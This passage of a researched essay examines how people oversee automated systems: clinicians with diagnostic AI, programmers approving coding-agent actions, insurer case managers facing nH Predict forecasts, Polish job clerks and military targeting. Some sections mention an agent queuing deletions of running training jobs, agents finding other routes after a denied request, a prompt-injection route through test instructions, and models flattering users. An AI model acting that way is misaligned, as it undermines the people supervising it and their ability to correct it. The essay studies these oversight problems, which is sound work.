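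The experiment exaggerated some things. A real AI would rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero in the space of 40 cases, and doctors usually have other information about a patient besides a heart sound. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or boredom could have contributed to the results. On the other hand, a subtler failure might be harder to notice, and doctors in a clinic have less time than the participants, who could replay each recording as often as they liked.

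### Asking doctors to judge first

Having participants answer before they see the AI's recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help their participants detect and override wrong recommendations.

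Judging first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the 24 people who judged first got 52% of their answers right, compared with 65% for the 24 who saw the recommendation first. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but scores within each group varied so widely that the gap in the last block alone could well be due to chance. The result is stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

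Forming their own view first does not give people a reason to keep it, as the Greenfields trial also suggested. Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Judging first may be worth keeping for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could help doctors preserve their diagnostic skills, because they keep making their own diagnoses, but that it takes extra time. It also creates a record of every disagreement. No single doctor is likely to keep count, but a hospital's software could, and a jump from two disagreements in ten to eight in ten would be easy to notice.

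### Practice for one problem, warnings for the other

If the Polish doctors had lost some skill, they would have needed practice, and a warning would not have helped because they already knew the software was off. The participants in the heart-sound trial needed to know that the AI had stopped working. More practice might have done little, because they could classify recordings as well at the end of the trial as at the start.

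In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which happens in the moment, from a gradual change they call skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, doctors turn their attention from the part of a task that software has taken over to something else. For example, an endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this shift becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent or misleading.

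They propose regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. An audit of assisted work alone could show excellent results while doctors were losing the ability to work unaided. Practice on real patients could harm them if the doctor misses something the AI would have found. Simulation avoids that risk, but it is less clear how well it maintains the skill.

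For malfunctions, Schlicker and colleagues look beyond the individual doctor to hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients and may spot a shift that no one at the bedside could see. The AI can also indicate when it is uncertain, although a faulty system may be wrong about that too. Duke Health's *Comment* on a 2026 paper lists four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Participants in the heart-sound trial had plenty of time and the final say on every recording, but they lacked up-to-date knowledge of the system.

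In a real hospital, doctors may have less authority to overrule an AI than they appear to. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, imagines a doctor who overrules the AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the AI could seem safer. Practice and better monitoring don't remove that incentive, because it depends on how much room the hospital gives doctors to disagree with the AI.

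Some skills may not be worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he said, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. His example applies to skills that serve only as a fallback, provided that the new method covers the emergencies. But an endoscopist also uses her ability to recognise an adenoma to judge whether the software's markers are right, so if she loses that ability, she can no longer check the software or do the work without it.

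### How long the effects last

Nobody has established how quickly doctors lose skill, if they do, or how quickly they recover it. The Polish study covered about three months of exposure and did not follow the doctors after the software was permanently removed. The Norwegian trial did follow doctors after removal, but it combined all the colonoscopies from the final phase, so the average could have hidden a dip in the first weeks. Measuring the same doctors repeatedly after removal would show whether they recover in days, as one would expect of a lapse in attention, or only after months of practice.

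The Japanese results are somewhat reassuring about three years of use, but evidence from outside medicine is less reassuring about longer periods. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their work differs from an endoscopist's in many ways, but a decade of use is closer to the length of a career than three months.

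Replying to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. Sánchez concludes that existing research does not establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The least is known about new doctors. So far, the direct evidence on how doctors who trained with detection software manage without it comes from three people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that the software helps beginners while they are using it, and names their performance without AI after training as the priority question for research. An experienced doctor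 who had let her searching lapse could try to go back to how she worked before, but a doctor who trained with the software would have no earlier way of working to return to.

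## Programmers who approve the work of AI agents

Doctors in the heart-sound trial reviewed 40 AI recommendations each. A programmer who supervises an AI agent may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). She can refuse any of the agent's requests, but she often has to decide from a single line of text while trying to finish a project.

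### What the programmer approves

A coding agent repeatedly reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for permission by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The programmer could approve the request, refuse it or tell the agent not to ask again. The agent's finished changes usually go into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they join the team's shared code.

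To refuse a command sensibly, a programmer needs to know what it will do and whether she could undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval did not explain enough (some cases involved both).

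A pull request is hard to judge because the reviewer needs to know what the code is for, how it affects the rest of the system and how else someone could have written it. Passing tests shows only that the code does what the tests check. The reviewer can at least see the changes themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that previews of file changes and summaries of plans give users the most information, while the most common kind of request in commercial products shows a single raw command and gives very little.

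*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to approve agents' actions, notes that after a user denies a request, agents look for another way to do the task. The new method may be safer, but if it isn't, the programmer has to recognise the same problem in a different command.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers got a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused.

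Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many things stop paying attention to them. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, since even early on about five in six testers approved the command. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests without paying attention, or not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. People working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

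The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently can refuse when a request is less frequent and easier to understand. The two rates aren't fully comparable, though, since a programmer might reject a safe plan because she wants something else built.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving, so companies should not read it as growing trust. Some users set the agent to ask less often or not at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of its command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval.

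The automated check, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A second AI system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so a person reviewing everything the check allowed would have caught very few more.

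Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* on his software blog, agrees that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe. But he wants more independent evidence for auto mode, and he doubts it could stop an attack in which the instructions for running a project's tests tell the agent to fetch a malicious package. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which doesn't depend on a human or an AI noticing the bad command.

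If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. She then has to judge an unusual run of requests after a long time without judging any, much like Bainbridge's plant operator. People may pay more attention to rare requests than to constant ones, but the experiment did not test people who rarely get them.

Attackers could also exploit a tired reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

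### From approving to interrupting

Programmers can supervise an agent by approving each step, or by letting it run and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, using data from before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one instruction), compared with 5% for fairly new users.

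Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed. This is plausible, because people who approve each action before it runs have little reason to interrupt, and users would probably not interrupt more if they had stopped supervising.

The rise in interruptions by experienced users is weaker evidence that they supervise well. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, which would leave more time to interrupt in each turn. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced. To find out whether interrupting works as a check, researchers would need to measure how often users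 stop an agent that is going wrong, perhaps by planting an error in a running session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. They made only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change and what code to write.

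Knowing the subject helped when the work went badly. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success confirmed by the record, compared with 4% of those with novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never programmed. She can reject a wrong result without reading the code. However, the evidence of success was largely passing tests, saved work and the user's approval, so a session could count as a success even if the user and the tests had both missed a flaw. Claude also rated expertise and outcome from the same transcripts, and may have taken a smooth session as a sign of an expert user.

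### Learning to program with AI

To find such a flaw, a reviewer must be able to read code and work out why it fails. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire that skill while AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. They randomly assigned the developers to work with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz to take without AI.

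The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The assistant could see their code and would write a correct answer if asked. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors.

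The developers without AI had made more errors while working, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them how to debug. Within the AI group, scores varied greatly depending on how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
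| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. If the questions caused the difference, asking them would preserve learning and take little extra time. But developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score comes from two people.

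Participants took the quiz right after the task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last. The trial was also about failure to learn a skill, which is a different problem from an experienced programmer losing one.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understood a particular piece of code, which is closer to what a reviewer does. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent worked faster and produced more accurate pages. But they did much worse when asked what was in the code and what particular parts of it were for, even though they had been able to review every edit and read summaries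 of the agent's work. They were not clearly worse at answering questions about how the page would behave if part of the code changed.

More skilled students understood their code better whichever tool they used. With the agent, though, novices submitted pages as accurate as those of skilled students, so an employer could not tell from the finished work alone who could review it. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted in the instructions tended to understand less, but they were not randomly assigned to work this way and may have been less interested from the start.

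### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

These studies each cover a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers design agents in ways that make oversight difficult, and that over time "oversight degrades the overseer", as people who keep using the agents lose the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires.

The first half of the argument is well supported. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee their consequences while plans, commands and explanations appear faster than she can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The planted-command experiment is also consistent with this half of the argument.

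The claim that supervising AI agents makes programmers worse at it is mostly inferred from decades of research into other kinds of automation and from newer studies of AI in other tasks. One of the newer studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and Mitchell and colleagues call it initial evidence. No study in this research followed programmers over months of supervising agents to test whether they became worse at it. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect that they would, but reviewing code gives programmers some practice at reading it, whereas an operator watching a steady dial gets almost no practice.

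The argument also combines tiredness with loss of skill. A tester who refuses fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests probably still knows how to recognize one. A break might restore her attention, but it would not help a developer who never learned to debug.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk that poor oversight makes later AI systems harder to oversee. If a company trains its agent partly on whether users approve its plans, and tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training favours those plans. The next version then produces more of them and users check even less, which can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it requires a company to treat approval as success without checking it against anything else. They do have evidence for one step: people prefer and trust models that flatter them,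 which suggests that users can approve of poor work.

The proposals for developers assume that expert attention is scarce. An agent should have clear limits on what it may do alone. Software should check whatever needs no judgement, and the agent should present related actions as one batch. Before an important decision, the user might record her own view or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?"

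Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers schedule regular work without AI, provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work, and drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to detect when a reviewer has stopped looking, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

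Presenting work in larger, more meaningful units looks promising, given the finding that users often reject plans. Recording a view first looks less promising, because it did not improve doctors' performance overall in the heart-sound trial. Better explanations would help only if people had time to read them, which is why Mitchell and colleagues think better tools cannot solve the problem without changes at work.

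Auto mode is partly in line with their proposals, since it spares people many trivial decisions. Its benefit then depends on how people use the attention it saves. Anthropic reports that customers' staff who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which someone has to review. Boonstra (2026), a Google software engineer who described submitting an enormous pull request herself, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. If a company uses the saved time to run more agents, its reviewers may have fewer interruptions but less time for each change.

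### Working without the agent

Unlike doctors, programmers can often undo a mistake, because teams keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents its customers had built appeared irreversible, although Claude made that judgement without seeing the full context of each action. Someone still has to notice the problem before the team can restore an old version, and restoring it does not undo a leak of customer data.

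The experiment by Balepur and colleagues also tested how well students could continue without the agent. After building their page, they all had 20 minutes to add features with only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they began with more complete pages. They did worse once the analysis accounted for this head start. This adjusted comparison is less reliable because the agent had caused part of the head start, but the result fits with their weaker grasp of the code. A team in that position could keep working for a while after losing its agent, as long as its existing code was good.

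In the longer term, human review of agents' work depends on junior programmers, who learn by doing the simpler work that agents now do well. A company that stops hiring them would not notice a shortage of reviewers until its experienced staff began to leave. It is unclear how many companies have stopped hiring juniors because of AI rather than to cut costs for other reasons. Hiring them would not be enough if they spent their first years delegating to AI the way the lowest-scoring developers in the Trio trial did.

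### Programmers at AI companies

Some of the programmers who review AI-written code are building the next AI systems. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers review the code afterwards. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said AI's help in designing, training and debugging its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress.

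A flaw that a reviewer misses in a shopping site puts that site at risk, but one she misses in code that trains or monitors a model could weaken the checks on every later system that relies on that code. This can happen even if the model did not try to deceive her.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that AI does not yet build itself there. It is weaker evidence that people control the work, because steering can mean redesigning a change or just sending the agent a few more instructions, and a person can send instructions without understanding the code.

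Almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, according to staff Willison interviewed. In one incident there, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Judging by the experiment, a person clicking through requests might well have approved them. Using an AI check instead was probably safer in that case, but someone at the company then has to understand the check well enough to notice when it fails and to know what to do without it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

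Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its automation. Counting the changes that involved a human would not be enough, because the count would include approvals given without thought. Companies would learn more by planting errors in pull requests to see whether reviewers catch them, particularly if they also recorded whether reviewers could explain what was wrong and fix it without the agent.

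## Case reviewers who may override a score but rarely do

A programmer who refuses an agent's request usually loses only a little time. At naviHealth, a company that managed nursing home care for American health insurers, staff who disagreed with an algorithm reportedly risked their jobs. Most of them were nurses and therapists who knew how to judge whether a patient could safely go home, but they said the company did not give them the freedom to disagree.

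Much of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, whose four articles from 2023 appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' finalist page. UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, denies their main conclusion, and a lawsuit about it is ongoing.

### What nH Predict forecast

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage. A patient leaving hospital may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it. NaviHealth reviewed these stays for UnitedHealth's own insurance arm, its competitor Humana and many regional insurers.

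Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimated how long the patient would stay. Ross and Herman describe a case manager entering the details of a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager answered questions such as how much trouble the man had eating with a spoon, and within minutes the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

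An estimate like this reflects how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed care. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias, pointed out that some people leave a nursing home because they cannot afford to remain. Patients sicker than the average for their group will also tend to need care for longer than estimated. NaviHealth had published no study of the algorithm's accuracy, so it made sense for someone who knew the patient to be able to override it.

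Overriding the forecast meant keeping a patient in care past the predicted date, with the insurer still paying. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve more care, but only medical directors, who are physicians, may deny coverage. A case manager who cannot tell whether the care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. NaviHealth has about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors.

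On paper these rules favour the patient, because a nurse can extend a stay without a doctor but only a doctor can end coverage. But former case managers told Ross and Herman that they often did not dare to ask for an extension, and that when they did ask, the answer was usually no.

### The target for length of stay

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth gave case managers a target for how closely their patients' stays should match the forecasts. In 2022, the patients' combined days were supposed to be within 3% of what nH Predict had projected. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays were supposed to be less than 101 days.

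The two targets may not be fully comparable. The 2023 document counted short stays, in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, but the 2022 document did not mention them. Counting short stays brings the total down, so the new target may have been less strict than it appears.

A 1% margin left case managers little room to extend stays beyond the forecast. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, for a total of 459 days. The margin allows fewer than five extra days for the whole group, so one patient who needs another five days would exceed it unless someone else left early.

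She could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the time each patient needs varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of six days. The total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 31 days (six times the square root of 27). A case manager who gave everyone exactly the right amount of care would exceed the 1% margin about 44% of the time.

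Across many thousands of patients these differences would largely cancel out, so the target makes more sense for a company than for one employee. A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% figure relied on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a case manager missed the target, and would not apply it to an individual patient's care. But the target also appeared in one case manager's goals for 2023 and in a presentation that tracked case managers' monthly results.

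### What happened to staff who disagreed

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a naviHealth case manager, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including one for length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. Her account suggests that departing from the forecasts contributed to her dismissal, but it does not show that she would have kept her job if her patients had left by the forecast dates.

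Other former employees described milder consequences. Managers asked why a patient had stayed past the predicted date, and if it happened repeatedly, they questioned whether the case manager needed retraining. Several of these employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

Some case managers disagreed with the forecast, but their objections had no effect. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians had cut off payment for seriously ill patients whom the staff had marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth later said the company did not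 know of these complaints and trained its physicians to read the whole file.

For each article, Ross and Herman spoke to only a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and people who left unhappy may have been more willing to talk. The internal documents are better evidence of what managers wanted. Neither the interviews nor the documents show how many patients left too early.

### UnitedHealth's reply

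UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to deny care. It says the tool helps families and nursing homes plan ahead, for example by arranging home care or safety equipment before the patient leaves, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast.

At least one older case does not fit this account. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars. The case shows that a medical director could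 rely on the forecast, but it does not show that UnitedHealth made a practice of this, because Walter had a different insurer and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

Even if UnitedHealth's description of the medical directors is accurate, the forecast could still have affected who received care. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that case managers use nH Predict to help schedule patient reviews, though it says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. At each review, the case manager either approves more care or refers the case to a medical director. If she feels pressure to match the forecast, she may refer a patient whose care she would otherwise have approved. The medical director would then be considering a denial only because of the forecast, even if the director ignored it when making the decision.

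### Where the lawsuit stands

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage.

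The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the denials that were never appealed. A reversal rate is also different from the rate at which the algorithm's forecasts were wrong.

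In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise. The court could find that a physician made every denial without deciding how free the case managers were to disagree.

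The dispute over evidence bears more directly on that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, but not the tool's source code or data. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

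The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court cited this finding to explain why older documents were relevant, and has not ruled on what caused the increase. NaviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its algorithm, so the increase cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone.

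UnitedHealth still denies the allegations. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator. The court agreed on 1 September. Three days later the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), in which it points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action on behalf of other patients.

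In May, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December to request certification and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court gave the families' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists no certification or judgment among the main filings up to 18 September. The company has renamed naviHealth "Home & Community Care", according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

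### Unemployment clerks in Poland

People might rarely override a score even without a numerical target. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a study for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, examined the scheme. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, which the software used to score how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to return to it. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, could get the least help.

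Clerks could change the computed profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in 100. In a 2019 article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Niklas listed the reasons as lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective. The first two are constraints the workplace put on clerks. The third is closer to automation bias, and more time or protection would not necessarily change it, because clerks who think the profile is objective would need evidence that it can be wrong.

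The figure may also miss some of the clerks' influence. Clerks entered the answers themselves. A clerk who expected an unfair result could have rephrased a question or chosen a more favourable answer before the software calculated the profile, and nobody would have recorded that as an override.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify in the law itself what data job centres could collect for profiling, and could not leave this to a ministerial regulation. The ruling led the government to abolish profiling in 2019. It did not depend on whether clerks had been able to disagree with the software.

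### Why agreeing costs less

A reviewer with too many cases may agree with the software because disagreeing takes longer. The naviHealth case manager who entered the 17-day patient had 27 patients at the time and had recently had 40. Suppose that each patient takes an hour of routine work a week, such as collecting records and calling the family, and that arguing for a longer stay takes another 90 minutes, while accepting the forecast takes no extra time. With 27 patients, routine work leaves 13 hours of a 40-hour week, enough to argue for eight extensions. With 40 patients, it fills the whole week, and the case manager could ask for an extension only by working late or neglecting another patient.

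In this example, a heavier caseload makes overrides rarer even though the case manager's skill, the patients' needs and the formal rules stay the same. Requiring a doctor to approve each decision does not help much if the doctor is just as short of time. Potter describes a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, which alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors were signing off on denials without reviewing the claims.

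As at the loan officer's bank, managers at naviHealth wanted explanations for disagreement, in this case for stays that ran past the forecast. A training document suggested that case managers reply "Why would this patient be any different?" when a nursing home thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Asking for that evidence is reasonable, but the forecast needed evidence too, and nobody reported that managers asked case managers to explain why a patient was similar enough to the others in the database for the forecast to apply.

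Even after a company relaxes its rules, extra paperwork can discourage people from using their new freedom. Until November 2023, naviHealth staff who reviewed requests for rehabilitation could not approve certain groups of patients, including most permanent nursing home residents, and had to send those cases to a physician. When the company dropped many of these restrictions, one employee said, managers asked staff to record approvals for nursing home residents in a spreadsheet. The employee refused. A company spokesperson said she did not know of any such instruction.

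Blame can have a similar effect, because a wrong override is often easier to trace to the reviewer than a wrong agreement. The extra days appear in a case manager's results if she extends a stay unnecessarily, but if she accepts a forecast that is too short, the patient may go home, struggle and never appeal. Former staff told Ross and Herman that they did not always find out how patients had fared.

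Appeals exposed some of these mistakes but did not make overriding more attractive. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. She concluded that she should have talked to patients more about the forecast, rather than kept them in care longer. Another former case manager said that when a patient won, her supervisor had her request new medical records immediately so that the company could start another review and usually issue another denial. NaviHealth said it asked about appeals to improve its service, and that repeated denials could happen because an obstacle to going home had been removed or because it disagreed with the appeal decision.

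The length-of-stay target gave case managers another reason to accept a forecast, because five extra days counted against them equally whether or not the patient needed them. The target could therefore discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, and it gave case managers who were certain that a forecast was wrong the same reason to accept it as those who were unsure.

Some pressure on reviewers may be justified. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and longer stays expose patients to infections. One former case manager supported the algorithm because it helped people get home sooner, which is usually what they want. If no one checked extensions, a sympathetic reviewer might approve care that did little good. These are reasons to check extensions, but they do not explain why an insurer would check early departures less carefully. UnitedHealth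 also had a financial reason to prefer shorter stays, since it kept some of the money it did not spend on care.

As with the programmers' approvals, a low override rate alone does not show how often reviewers accepted a result they thought was wrong.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

Time pressure can be much greater in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February 2026. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked on different targets at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence,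 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All three explanations could be partly true, but only over-reliance would mean that people had trusted the system too much. Outdated intelligence could have misled even a careful reviewer, and an ignored warning would mean that someone had raised a concern but could not get others to act on it. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so it remains unclear whether anyone reviewing the target deferred to the AI.

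## Judges who override risk scores, and the argument for deferring

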